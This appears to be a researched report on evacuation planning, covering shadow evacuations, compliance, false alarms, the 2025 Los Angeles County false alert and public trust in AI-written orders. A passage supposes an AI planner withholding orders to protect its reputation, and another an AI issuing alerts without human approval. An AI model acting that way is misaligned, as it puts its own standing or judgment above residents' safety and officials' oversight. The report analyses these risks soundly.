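The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees emergency planning around reactors, uses a standard estimate that 20 percent of the people within 15 miles of a plant will leave without being told to. It says they would have "no significant impact on traffic movement," according to WITF's *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019). That is about half the share that left within the same distance in 1979. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, objected, but the NRC did not adopt its recommendations. NIRS, the group that published Gunter's article, quotes the auditors' concern that NRC guidance may be flawed if it fails to account for how many people would actually leave. NIRS had petitioned the NRC to extend the planning zones from 10 miles to 25.

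The commission's conclusion about traffic could be right in some places and wrong in others. In the city evacuations simulated in *Simulation Pipeline for Traffic Evacuation in Urban Areas* (2020), reducing the number of evacuees eased congestion only when the road network was already full. Likewise, in the flood example, if A were the only zone that had to leave and it had four hours before the water came, C's 1,000 vehicles would use capacity that A did not need, and nobody would be caught. A 20 percent shadow around a rural plant may therefore be harmless, while the same percentage near a city could trap people close to the reactor.

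For the commission, Dotson and Jones (2005) identified 230 US evacuations of at least 1,000 people between 1990 and mid-2003 and studied 50 in detail. No US reactor accident caused a mass evacuation in those years, and the period ended two years before Hurricane Rita. Those cases are weak evidence of how people respond to a reactor accident, which frightens people more than a flood of the same size. A safer approach would be to run the traffic model assuming that 20, 40 and 60 percent of people who were not told to leave do so, and report the percentage at which clearance time starts to rise.

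### Can a model predict who will leave?

Planners need to predict the size of the shadow evacuation, but household models predict individual decisions poorly. Darzi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no choice, to data from more than 800,000 phone users. Its inputs were the evacuation order, elevation, and the neighborhood's age, income, race and car ownership. The model's McFadden R² was 0.025, on a scale where 0 means it fits no better than the overall average and values near 1 mean a nearly perfect fit. Adding how much each person normally traveled raised it to 0.031.

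When people leave is also hard to predict. *Characterizing and Predicting Wildfire Evacuation Behavior* (2026) tested several models on whether households left early or late, and the best, again a logistic regression, was right 62 percent of the time. The same paper predicted how people traveled with 89 percent accuracy, probably because nearly everyone drove, so a model could score well by always guessing "car." Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.15 for how people traveled, compared with 0.24 for timing.

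One reason for these results is that people with similar incomes and houses can respond differently. In *Fleeing from hurricane Irma* (2020), Wong, Pel and colleagues reanalyzed the survey of 645 Floridians and found two groups, one keen to evacuate and one reluctant, that responded differently to mandatory orders. A model that assumes one average response would misjudge a neighborhood made up mostly of either group.

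Language models might predict evacuation decisions better than traditional statistical models because they can use information that doesn't fit into a table, such as a description of the smoke or of what a neighbor said. *From Perceptions to Decisions* (2025) combines a language model with a theory of how people respond to warnings, and reports better predictions than traditional models on surveys taken after wildfires. Such surveys are small; one taken after the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado had 334 usable responses.

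That result concerns whether a person leaves, but a planner also needs to know when, because 1,000 vehicles that are harmless on one day can be disastrous on another. Mendoza, Waldburger and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior*, criticize earlier language-model work for leaving out timing. Their simulated residents decide repeatedly, as smoke, alerts and traffic change. But the test they describe had only two residents, one cautious and one not, who walked home past a fire that did not move. The cautious one kept farther away, as its description implied. This shows that the model followed its instructions, not that real people behave this way, and Mendoza and colleagues call the value of such agents in emergencies uncertain.

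*An LLM-powered Agent Framework for Heterogeneous Evacuation Behavior Modeling* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It simulates people fleeing an armed attacker in a public square. After seeing the attacker, the simulated people judged the situation dangerous 99.6 percent of the time, but they had been instructed to treat such a sighting as strong evidence of danger. Fleeing an attacker is also a very different decision from leaving home two days before a storm.

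Language models may be better than older models at predicting who leaves, but nobody appears to have shown that they better predict the timing or size of a shadow evacuation. A fair test would give the model only what was known before a storm, ask it to predict departures by zone and hour, including zones without orders, and compare its predictions with phone records.

Better prediction of individuals might not help much, because a planner needs the total number of vehicles leaving each zone. If 10,000 households each had an independent one-in-three chance of leaving, the share who left would almost always be within one percentage point of a third. But real households' decisions are correlated because they see the same forecasts and news, and a disaster like Katrina can change thousands of decisions at once. The planner should therefore run scenarios at several departure rates, as it does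 for the storm's track.

### Reducing the shadow, or leaving room for it

Officials can reduce the shadow evacuation by drawing smaller zones, but it shrinks much less than the zone does. Suppose the people most likely to leave without an order are those less than a mile outside the boundary. Shrinking a square zone from 10 miles on a side to 5 cuts its area from 100 square miles to 25, but the area within a mile of it falls only from about 43 square miles to 23. A planner that estimated the shadow evacuation as a fixed percentage of the people it ordered out would badly underestimate it for small zones.

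Clear zone labels may matter more than zone size. After Rita, the counties around Houston grouped their zones by ZIP code, which most people know. There has not yet been another evacuation on Rita's scale to test those maps. Florida already had mapped zones in 2017, and a third of the people without an order left anyway, which is discouraging.

Another option is to tell people in unaffected areas to stay. Thornburgh did roughly this at Three Mile Island, when he told people within 10 miles to stay indoors, and it failed. His message also said that children nearby should leave and that he was acting out of "an excess of caution," which may have worried people more than it reassured them. A better message might give a reason that residents can check, such as the height of their street above the highest forecast surge. Nobody seems to have tested this in a real evacuation. The planner would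 have to be nearly certain, since people who stayed on its advice and were then flooded would have good reason to ignore it next time. Before Rita, forecasts were too uncertain to give much of the Texas coast that assurance.

Officials can leave room on the road for vehicles from zones that were not ordered to evacuate, without having to persuade anyone. In the flood example, they must give the order one hour earlier for every 1,000 of these vehicles. They must then act on an older forecast, so they will order more evacuations that turn out to be false alarms. Reserving lanes for the ordered zones would avoid this, but police would have to know where each car had come from.

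Extra road capacity is better than extra time where officials can provide it. In the simulated city evacuations, opening inbound lanes to outbound traffic worked significantly better than normal traffic management. Texas opened inbound lanes for Hurricane Rita, but more than a day late. A planner that expected a large shadow evacuation would have had a reason to recommend opening them before the first order went out.

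Shorter trips would also help. Most people who evacuated for Irma without a mandatory order traveled more than 20 miles, and persuading them to stay with a friend across town may be easier than persuading them to stay home.

A planner could also measure the shadow evacuation as it forms. If a highway carries 500 more vehicles an hour than the ordered zones could have sent, the extra vehicles are coming from elsewhere, and the planner can bring forward the next order or ask for more lanes. It should use road sensors for this and not rely on navigation apps alone. Before Irma, Google's travel times out of the Florida Keys were slightly above normal from the evening of September 9, while a state detector near Key Largo was counting fewer than 100 vehicles. Marasco and colleagues think the estimates probably reflected past traffic at those hours more than the cars on the road.

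## Why do people disbelieve or ignore an order?

Phone records from Hurricane Irma show that 42 percent of people under a mandatory evacuation order stayed, while a third of people left without an order. Some who stayed doubted the danger or the officials, and others had no way to leave. A planner that has only the compliance rate can't tell these groups apart, and a more persuasive message would help only the people who had doubts.

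### From a warning to a departure

Researchers often describe the steps between an order and the public's response with the Protective Action Decision Model, which Lindell and Perry (2012) revised to fit newer evidence. It begins with people noticing official warnings, signs of the hazard such as smoke, or neighbors packing their cars. They have to receive this information, pay attention to it and understand it. In Saragosa, Texas, an English-language radio station broadcast a tornado warning that never reached residents who listened to Spanish-language stations.

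People then form beliefs about the threat, about the ways they could protect themselves, and about whoever is advising them. They consider whether officials know what they are talking about, whether they are honest, and whose job it is to protect the household. With those beliefs in mind, they work through five questions:

1. Is the threat real?
2. Do I need to protect myself from it?
3. What could I do?
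4. Which of those is best?
5. Do I have to do it now?

Anyone who can't answer one of these questions looks for more information, typically from a different source and by a different channel. Someone who gets a phone alert might turn on the television or call a relative. Lindell and Perry consider most of this sensible and note that panic is rare. But checking takes time, and a vague warning can keep people checking until it is too late to leave. An order that states the danger, the zone, the deadline and the route covers most of the questions at once.

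Few people go through every step in order, and a source they trust completely might get them to leave without explaining why. Officials can seldom rely on punishment instead, because somebody would have to check who had stayed.

Lindell and Perry concede that it still isn't entirely clear what makes people act. Perceived risk usually predicts evacuation, but some studies of longer-term precautions, such as preparing a house for an earthquake, found no link. Their model is therefore more useful for finding where a warning failed than for predicting how many people will leave.

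### Distrust and inability

In the model, distrust affects people early, when they judge the source and the threat. At the end, people who have decided to go may still be unable to leave because they have no car, safe road or safe place to stay, or because a disability prevents them from traveling. Families are also unlikely to leave a fast-moving disaster until they have found one another or agreed where to meet.

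Lack of money is a common obstacle to evacuating. *Social Factors as Modifiers of Hurricane Irene Evacuation Behavior in Beaufort County* cites earlier research that found people were less likely to evacuate if they lacked transportation or money for fuel, food and lodging. *Individual hurricane evacuation intentions during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that hotel costs were the main obstacle for coastal Floridians in the 2019 hurricane season. By June 2020 the main obstacle was fear of infection, although the surveys behind these two findings used different methods and samples.

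Residents can drop out at several points before they evacuate. Suppose 90 percent of the residents in a zone receive an order, 80 percent of those understand that it applies to them, 85 percent of those believe they are in danger, and 90 percent of those are able to leave. Compliance is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or 55 percent.

| Change | Compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Everyone who understands the order believes it | 65% |
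| Everyone who wants to leave can | 61% |
| 95% of recipients, not 80%, understand that it applies to them | 65% |

A moderate improvement in understanding would achieve at least as much as removing all disbelief. Poor understanding may also be the biggest obstacle in practice, since most people in mandatory evacuation zones in Silver's Irma survey didn't seem to know they were in one.

A planner that learned only from compliance rates might respond to the 55 percent with more alarming messages. These wouldn't help people without cars, and they could draw more people onto the roads from zones that weren't ordered to evacuate. Officials need to ask people why they stayed before choosing a remedy. The answers won't be perfectly reliable, because someone with nowhere to go has a reason to decide that the house is safe.

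### Do false alarms destroy trust?

Emergency managers have long worried about the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop listening after orders repeatedly turn out to be unnecessary.

The classic test with hurricanes comes from South Carolina. In 1996 the governor ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for hurricanes Bertha and Fran, both of which came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed 271 people at the entrances of large stores in Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports that 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran. About three in four had made the same choice both times.

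The team also asked whether people would leave for another hurricane. A third said yes, 21 percent said no and 48 percent said it depended, mainly on the storm's strength and path. Only a few of those who said no mentioned earlier storms that had missed. Most of that group thought their homes were safe, and 81 percent of them had stayed for both hurricanes.

Dow concluded that crying wolf played only a minor part in people's decisions. But Fran was the stronger storm, so more people would probably have left for it anyway. The survey would have looked the same even if the earlier false alarm had kept some people home. Between 15 and 18 percent of respondents named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source, compared with 6 to 8 percent who named the governor's office. Of those who answered "it depends," fewer than 2 percent would base their decision on an official order.

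Tornado warnings allow larger tests, because forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from United States tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with more and fewer false alarms. It adjusted for other influences, such as the tornado's strength and the length of the warning. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher.

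That is a large effect, but deaths are only indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) had interviewers telephone 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and ask what they had done. The study's coefficient implies that when a county's false alarm rate was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took any protective action were about 18 percent lower. Yet households hardly noticed the difference in false alarm rates. Nearly two thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and the rating didn't predict what they did.

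Only 11 percent of the households called took part. The sample came from 17 counties, so some other difference among those places could explain the pattern. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about this finding.

In *Cry Wolf Effect*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people online in the southeastern United States and found that the actual share of false alarms in a county had no effect on whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, with the odds rising about 8 percent for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share they perceived. Perhaps people who often take shelter are more likely to notice false alarms. On average, respondents estimated that 39 percent of warnings were false alarms, while the average in their counties was about 87 percent.

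Newer studies from Japan also disagree with one another. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, compared 127 municipalities in the 2018 floods and found more deaths, injuries and property losses where a larger share of flood warnings had been false alarms. The result is tentative because they had no record of earlier warnings in each municipality and estimated the shares from figures for whole prefectures, recorded during the floods themselves.

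*Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 997 residents of flood-prone Kyushu. People who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, but as in the United States, their impressions didn't follow the actual record of false alarms. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions* (Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi, 2025) used statistical matching to compare similar people among 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, after a heavy-rain warning. Those with a low opinion of earlier warnings were about as likely as the others to protect themselves.

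| Study | More actual false alarms | More perceived false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not studied |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No effect |
| Lim and colleagues | No effect | Slightly more protective action |
| Kotani and colleagues | More deaths, injuries and losses | Not studied |
| Watanabe and colleagues | No effect on perception | Less evacuation |
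| Matsuda and colleagues | Not studied | No significant effect |

False alarms probably reduce compliance somewhat, at least for tornadoes, but the evidence doesn't suggest that a few of them destroy trust. The three studies that found harm from actual false alarms all compared places, and places where storms are hard to forecast may differ in other ways that put people at risk. In the surveys of people's perceptions, it is hard to separate cause from effect.

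None of the tornado studies measures evacuation. Sheltering from a tornado may mean half an hour in the basement, while a needless evacuation can mean days of travel and lost pay, so people might resent a false evacuation order more. But they can also watch a hurricane for days and see why officials were worried.

Experiments also haven't settled whether false alarms make people less likely to comply. In one by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn at the University of Washington, people used weather warnings to decide whether to take precautions. PreventionWeb presents it as the first evidence that false alarms contribute to noncompliance, while Lim and colleagues cite it as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both could be true if people react to large differences in false alarms but not to small ones.

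### How much the dispute matters to a planner

The cost of lost trust can go straight into the rule for deciding when to order an evacuation. Let T be the number of additional deaths in the next strike because a false alarm made people less willing to leave. As before, p is the probability that the hazard strikes, C is the cost of evacuating and L is the loss that an order prevents. An order now costs C plus, if the hazard misses, T. It is worth giving when pL > C + (1 − p)T, which simplifies to

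p > (C + T)/(L + T).

In the earlier hurricane example, C was 4, L was 45 and the threshold was 8.9 percent. Fifty people would have died without an order and 5 with one, as if 90 percent had complied, so each percentage point of compliance saved half a life. If a false alarm lowers compliance in the next strike by one point, T is 0.5 and the threshold rises only to 9.9 percent. If it lowers compliance by ten points, T is 5 and the threshold roughly doubles, to 18 percent.

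Dow's survey suggests a T near the low end for hurricanes, but the tornado studies are consistent with a larger one. A planner could start with a small T and revise it as officials measure compliance after each false alarm. All these studies concern warnings from people, and a false alarm known to come from an AI planner might reduce later compliance by more or less.

Missed evacuations may also damage trust. In a 2015 survey described by Kotani and colleagues, Ripberger and colleagues found that Americans who perceived more missed tornadoes or more false alarms trusted the National Weather Service less. People with less trust were also less willing to act on future warnings. A planner that held back orders to protect its reputation could therefore damage it by failing to order a necessary evacuation.

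Frequent orders can also teach people to stay when no order comes. Kotani and colleagues describe a 2016 Japanese experiment by Oikawa and Katada that compared issuing advisories often, to avoid missing a disaster, with issuing them rarely, to avoid false alarms. Frequent advisories increased evacuation at first, but the gain faded, and people came to treat the absence of an advisory as a reason to stay. An AI planner that issued orders often and usually got them right could teach residents the same habit, which would be dangerous if it lost its data and failed to issue an order.

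### What helps after a false alarm

The public and forecasters define false alarms differently. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if it can't confirm a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in effect. When Trainor's team asked people what a false alarm was, 41 percent described a reasonable warning for an event that didn't happen as predicted, and 35 percent described a warning issued without good cause. Watanabe's respondents tended to accept a flood warning as correct if the river had reached a dangerous level, even if no flood followed.

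Officials may therefore lose less trust after a near miss if they show people how close the hazard came. Lim's respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm, but no more anger. Watanabe and colleagues found that false alarms discouraged evacuation less among people who felt positive about them, and suggested presenting them as evacuation drills.

In 2026 Wellington, New Zealand, declared an emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters expected a powerful swell to flood coastal homes. Hundreds of people left, the damage was limited, and critics asked whether officials had overreacted. Eaves, Dyer and Renwick (2026) propose in *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* that officials publish a review after such events and let communities help set the thresholds that trigger action. An AI planner could make these reviews easier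 by saving the forecast, probability and threshold behind each order.

Including the probability in a warning may also help. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, people were more likely to trust and follow warnings that did, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But stating the probability could backfire in an evacuation. An order given at a 9 percent chance of a strike may be right for the zone as a whole, but residents who read "9 percent" might reasonably decide to stay. Officials would have to explain what residents could lose by staying.

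Warnings can become less effective even when people have good reason to believe them. Air raid alerts in Ukraine prevented as many as 45 percent of casualties in the first months of the war, but their effect weakened over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023). People there had to respond to alerts for months, far more often than a county orders an evacuation, so a closer comparison is a wildfire season in which the same hillside gets several warnings.

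### Distrust that no false alarm caused

Five days before Hurricane Irma reached Florida, Rush Limbaugh, then the most popular talk-radio host in the United States, told listeners that hurricane warnings served a political agenda on climate change. Two days later, he hinted that he was evacuating.

Long, Chen and Rohla (2020) estimated in *Political Storms* that 34 percent of likely Trump voters evacuated before Hurricane Irma, compared with 45 percent of likely Clinton voters. They used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas. They inferred each owner's home from where the phone spent the night, and the owner's probable 2016 vote from the results in that precinct. Owners counted as having evacuated if they spent more than 24 hours at places at least 100 meters from home.

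The gap remained at 10 to 11 percentage points when the researchers compared people living within 150 meters of each other, who faced nearly the same surge and wind. This makes it unlikely that the gap arose because Clinton voters lived in more exposed places, such as coastal cities. The gap also remained after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences between neighborhoods.

The timing suggests that the broadcast caused the gap in evacuation rates. UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* reports that the two groups left at about the same rate in the two days before the broadcast. The gap was widest over the next two days and peaked at the same time as Google searches for Limbaugh's name and "hurricane." The article reports no such gap in earlier hurricanes.

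This is good evidence that a political divide opened within days, but weaker evidence that Limbaugh alone caused it. The researchers didn't know who had heard him, and mainstream outlets repeated his claims to many people who hadn't. They also matched phones to National Hurricane Center watches and warnings rather than county evacuation orders, so the study doesn't measure compliance with orders, and some people who stayed may not have been ordered to leave.

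A planner couldn't have prevented this by issuing fewer false alarms. In the decision model, Limbaugh attacked people's beliefs about the forecasters' motives, and listeners who accepted the attack could dismiss even a perfect forecast. Eaves and colleagues describe a milder case in New Zealand in April 2026. Some councils in Hawke's Bay declared emergencies ahead of a former tropical cyclone, but a local mayor refused to join them, suggesting that the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. Eaves and colleagues call the result "institutional trust fatigue" because the dispute is about the government rather than the warnings.

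A person's worldview, as well as their party, affects whether they obey. *Individualists are less likely to obey hurricane evacuation orders* (2020) describes research by Rebecca Morss and colleagues on how worldviews affect responses to hurricane risks. Morss said that some people need only one message from the authorities, while others need to hear about the risk several times, from different sources, or see it for themselves. A planner that issued only one order would fail to persuade the second group. Officials could have a radio host, a pastor or a fire chief repeat the message.

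Rumors take officials away from other work. During the 2020 Oregon wildfires, the FBI and other agencies had to plead with residents to ignore false claims that far-left militants had set the fires.

Accurate information can do harm once it is out of date. A review of the Eaton Fire found that the phrase "the fire is moving east" spread online and made residents complacent. It was accurate early in the evening, but people who repeated it after the first reports of westward spread were sharing outdated information. A planner with reliable information about the fire could watch for outdated claims like this one and draft timestamped corrections.

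### The false alert of January 9, 2025

Two days after the Eaton Fire began, Los Angeles County mistakenly sent nearly 10 million people an evacuation warning meant for a few neighborhoods near the Kenneth Fire.

Staff wrote the message in Genasys ALERT, part of the software that the county used to draw its zones, and selected the zones that should receive it. Genasys then had to send the message and a polygon outlining the target area to the federal system that delivers alerts to phones, but only the message arrived. The software neither stopped the message nor warned staff that the polygon was missing, so the message went to the whole county at 3:56 p.m.

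Genasys believes a network disruption interrupted the upload, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025). Garcia attributed the false alert to a software failure and also criticized its wording. The message was vague about the location, so people far from the fire couldn't easily tell that it wasn't meant for them.

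In a letter to Garcia, Los Angeles County (2025) said that its staff had targeted the message correctly and seen nothing wrong until it went out. Genasys traced the fault to a new version of its user interface but could not reproduce it. The network explanation is therefore plausible but unproven, and nobody can be sure that the company fixed the original cause. Genasys did add a safeguard that warns users before an alert goes to the whole county.

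The county canceled the alert within 2 minutes and 47 seconds. Cancellation should have stopped it from reaching more phones, but did not notify people who had already read it. The correction followed 20 minutes later. If one recipient in a thousand had set off in that time, 10,000 people would have been on the roads unnecessarily while the county was fighting several fires.

Phones then kept receiving old alerts for days, including some from other agencies. The county's April letter relayed federal officials' early explanation that cell equipment had released stored messages when power returned. Garcia's May report, published after federal agencies replied, rejected the idea that downed towers caused the repeats. It attributed them to overloaded networks, messages without unique identifiers and alerts set to stay active for a long time. The later explanation is probably better, and it implies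 that the repeats were a fault of the wider alert system and could happen again even with different software.

On January 10 the county stopped sending its own phone alerts and asked the state's emergency office to send them. County staff had to request each message, define the area and agree on the wording with the state's warning center. The county returned to Genasys on January 30, after the company tested its changes, and later sent several alerts about possible mudslides without error. It also added the date and time to its message templates. By December 2026, federal rules require phone companies to include maps in alerts that show the recipient's location relative to the emergency. These maps would let people check whether an alert is for them.

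Neither the county's letter nor the summary of Garcia's report includes any measure of whether people became less likely to obey later alerts. This would be hard to measure because nearly everyone in the county received the false alert and had also just seen what the fires did. Researchers could compare phone movements after later warnings in Los Angeles County and neighboring Ventura County, though the two counties also experienced the fires differently.

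A faulty dam siren in Carnation, Washington, has repeatedly sounded false alarms, and one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Her account shows how repeated technical faults can delay people, but not how common her reaction is or whether a single mistake has the same effect.

The safeguard that Genasys added works only if a person reads it. If an AI planner issued alerts without approval, nobody would notice that a warning meant for a few neighborhoods was about to go to 10 million people. The delivery software would have to block any alert whose target area was missing or far larger than the area under the order. It would also have to call an official immediately, because blocking a genuine order could leave people in the path of a fire.

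## Does it matter to people that a machine produced the order?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how residents respond to a real evacuation order that they know an AI system wrote or chose. People still approve the orders that today's systems help prepare, and officials who draft messages with chatbots have a reason to keep quiet about it. Most emergency management agencies don't permit the practice, though experts think it is already widespread, according to Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*

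The closest experiment is *To Run or Not to Run*, which researchers described at a conference in July 2025. The design calls for 420 people from a disaster-prone community to browse a simulated social media feed in which one post warns of a hurricane, tells people to evacuate and gives the location of a shelter. Half see the post attributed to an AI system and half to a person, and some in each half see a shelter address and route that locals would recognize as wrong. The researchers expected people to find the AI post less credible, and to lose more trust after an AI mistake than after a human one. Their abstract reports no results, so for now the evidence has to come from surveys and from experiments on other kinds of advice.

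### Opinions of AI forecasts

People rate AI weather forecasts well below the familiar physics-based ones. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, surveyed more than 6,000 adults and described the results in *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods*. About 80 percent said they would be confident making weather-related decisions with physics-based forecasts, compared with about 40 percent for AI forecasts. About 78 percent thought physics-based forecasts were accurate, compared with 45 percent for AI forecasts.

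Part of that gap comes from unfamiliarity. About a fifth of respondents didn't know how accurate AI forecasts would be, while fewer than 1 percent had no view on physics-based ones, according to the Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts*. Excluding people with no opinion, about 56 percent thought AI forecasts would be accurate, and the gap in perceived accuracy shrinks from 33 points to about 23.

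Americans seem less divided. In YouGov's *Weather Forecasts* (2025), a survey of 1,100 US adults, 28 percent thought human meteorologists were more reliable than algorithms, 5 percent thought the reverse, and 45 percent thought them equally accurate. The comparison is somewhat artificial, since human forecasters already rely on computer models. None of these surveys asked what people would do if a storm were two days away.

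The agency behind a message may matter more than the technology. In another 2025 poll, reported in Government Technology's *Do Americans trust AI more than they trust the government?*, 37 percent of 1,501 Americans trusted AI searches to provide reliable information, and 31 percent trusted information from the US government. But 69 percent of YouGov's respondents rated the National Weather Service trustworthy or very trustworthy. The questions differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a county would probably gain more by citing the Weather Service than by hiding its use of AI.

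### Why people drop an algorithm, and why they sometimes prefer one

Psychologists call people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical one "algorithm aversion." Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that the tendency was strongest after people had watched the algorithm make forecasts, even if they had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

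If people forgive software's mistakes less readily than officials' mistakes, an AI that orders hurricane evacuations would have a serious problem, because most justified orders turn out to be false alarms. Residents would see it apparently fail several times for every success. Surveys suggest that a few false alarms reduce trust in human officials only slightly, but nobody knows whether the public would be as forgiving toward software.

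*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person, even though they couldn't see how the algorithm worked.

The meta-analysis that best reconciles the conflicting findings so far is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), which pooled more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Raters judged how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task needed to be tailored to the individual. According to MIT Sloan, people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and tailoring was unnecessary, as in predicting a product's sales. Otherwise, they preferred a person.

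In an evacuation, people might readily accept a machine's estimate of how long a highway takes to clear, since making it requires no personal knowledge. Many will want to ask a human whether their family should leave with a grandmother on oxygen, because that question is personal. This is an inference from the framework, since the studies were not about evacuations.

A second meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), covered 440 effects from 76,142 participants, mostly consumers, and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If one person rated an AI's work and another rated a human's, the AI would get the lower rating about 56 percent of the time. Zehnle and colleagues argue that the resistance depends on context, is changing fast and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. The 420-person hurricane experiment would fail to detect an effect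 of that size about four times in ten.

The average may understate resistance to evacuation orders. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) cites earlier work in which aversion grew when automated advice influenced high-risk decisions.

### Following a machine too readily

People can also trust a machine too much in an emergency. In a 2016 experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues, a robot guided people through a building that then filled with artificial smoke while a fire alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot, although half had just seen it guide people badly. In further trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people didn't leave by the door they had come in through.

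The sample was so small that perhaps one person in ten would have refused in a larger one. By contrast, in virtual tests by the same group, people's trust in a robot fell by about half after it guided them badly through a computer maze. In the physical test, the smoke, the alarms and the presence of a researcher's robot in the corridor may have made the robot's directions look like the building's official plan. If so, people would be most likely to follow a bad AI order when they had the least time to check it.

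Far more people can now use a chatbot than will ever meet an evacuation robot. In May 2025, California launched one for Cal Fire, its fire agency. The governor's office promised "near-real-time emergency information" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Within weeks, reporters for The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) asked it whether the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was contained. The chatbot gave a six-day-old figure of 50 percent, when the fire was 85 percent contained.

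The chatbot also couldn't provide information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes gave no answer. It gave a packing list when asked about an "evacuation kit" but not when asked about a "go bag". About five people had tested the chatbot before its release, using questions they expected from the public. Cal Fire was already correcting some answers that summer, so the current version may do better.

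One of the planned corrections could make the chatbot more dangerous. A Cal Fire spokesman told The Markup that when a fire has no evacuation orders, the chatbot should answer that there don't appear to be any. That is helpful if the chatbot has a live feed of the orders, but with data six days old, it could give that answer to people in a new evacuation zone.

Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured this kind of failure by replaying 117 cases built from real National Weather Service records through an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude. An official alert was active in 69 of them. Without access to the alerts, the assistant implied that conditions were calm in 26 of those 69 cases, or 38 percent. Instructing it to disclose that it couldn't see alerts did not help. It made the error in 31 cases, an increase that could be due to chance. When it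 was given the alerts, it made the error in none of the 69.

The alerts also led to false alarms. With a neutral prompt, the assistant raised some alarm in 28 of the 32 cases where no alert was active. A more carefully written prompt eliminated these false alarms. The system also treated some of the Weather Service's test messages as real alerts. One person labeled all the responses, but the gap between 38 percent and zero is too large for a few disputed labels to explain.

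No reply in the study explicitly denied that an alert existed, so a user would have had nothing definite to check.

### Errors that residents can and can't see

In October 2026, a county emergency manager published an inaccurate graphic of the danger from Hurricane Isaias. He had asked a chatbot to show where the storm might hit the Alabama coast with a "sting jet," a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends from a storm. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety center at the University of Alabama, heard about the incident from a meteorologist and described it to Bittle. She said the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county. It is unknown whether any resident acted on the graphic.

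The subject of the graphic was reasonable, since some of Isaias's most destructive winds did strike west of its center, which raised the question of whether a sting jet had formed (Hudson, 2026, *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet*). A resident would therefore have had little reason to doubt the map, and even a careful official might have needed a meteorologist to find the error.

VICE's *An AI-Generated NWS Map Hallucinated Fake Towns in Idaho* reports that the National Weather Service published a wind forecast for rural Idaho with an AI-generated map that included "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod," towns that don't exist. Anyone who lived there could see that something was wrong. A plausible band of wind in the wrong place would be more dangerous because people would believe it.

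Fakes by outsiders may cause the reverse problem. *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here’s how to fix that* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) argues that people may hesitate over a genuine warning once they know that convincing fakes exist. The article doesn't test this, but the earlier evidence that many people check warnings against a second source makes it plausible.

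### The case for AI drafts

Officials' own messages are often poor. *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Jeannette Sutton's 2025 written testimony to a congressional subcommittee, says a good warning needs to include its source, the hazard, the location, the time and guidance on what to do. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5 percent of US phone alerts had all five. The source and the time were missing most often. Alerts of up to 360 characters were more often complete than those limited to 90.

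An order can include all five elements in under 170 characters, as in this invented example: "Pine County Sheriff: A wildfire is moving toward Pine Ridge. Everyone west of Mill Road must leave by 9 p.m. Take Route 12 south to Pine High School. Route 8 is closed."

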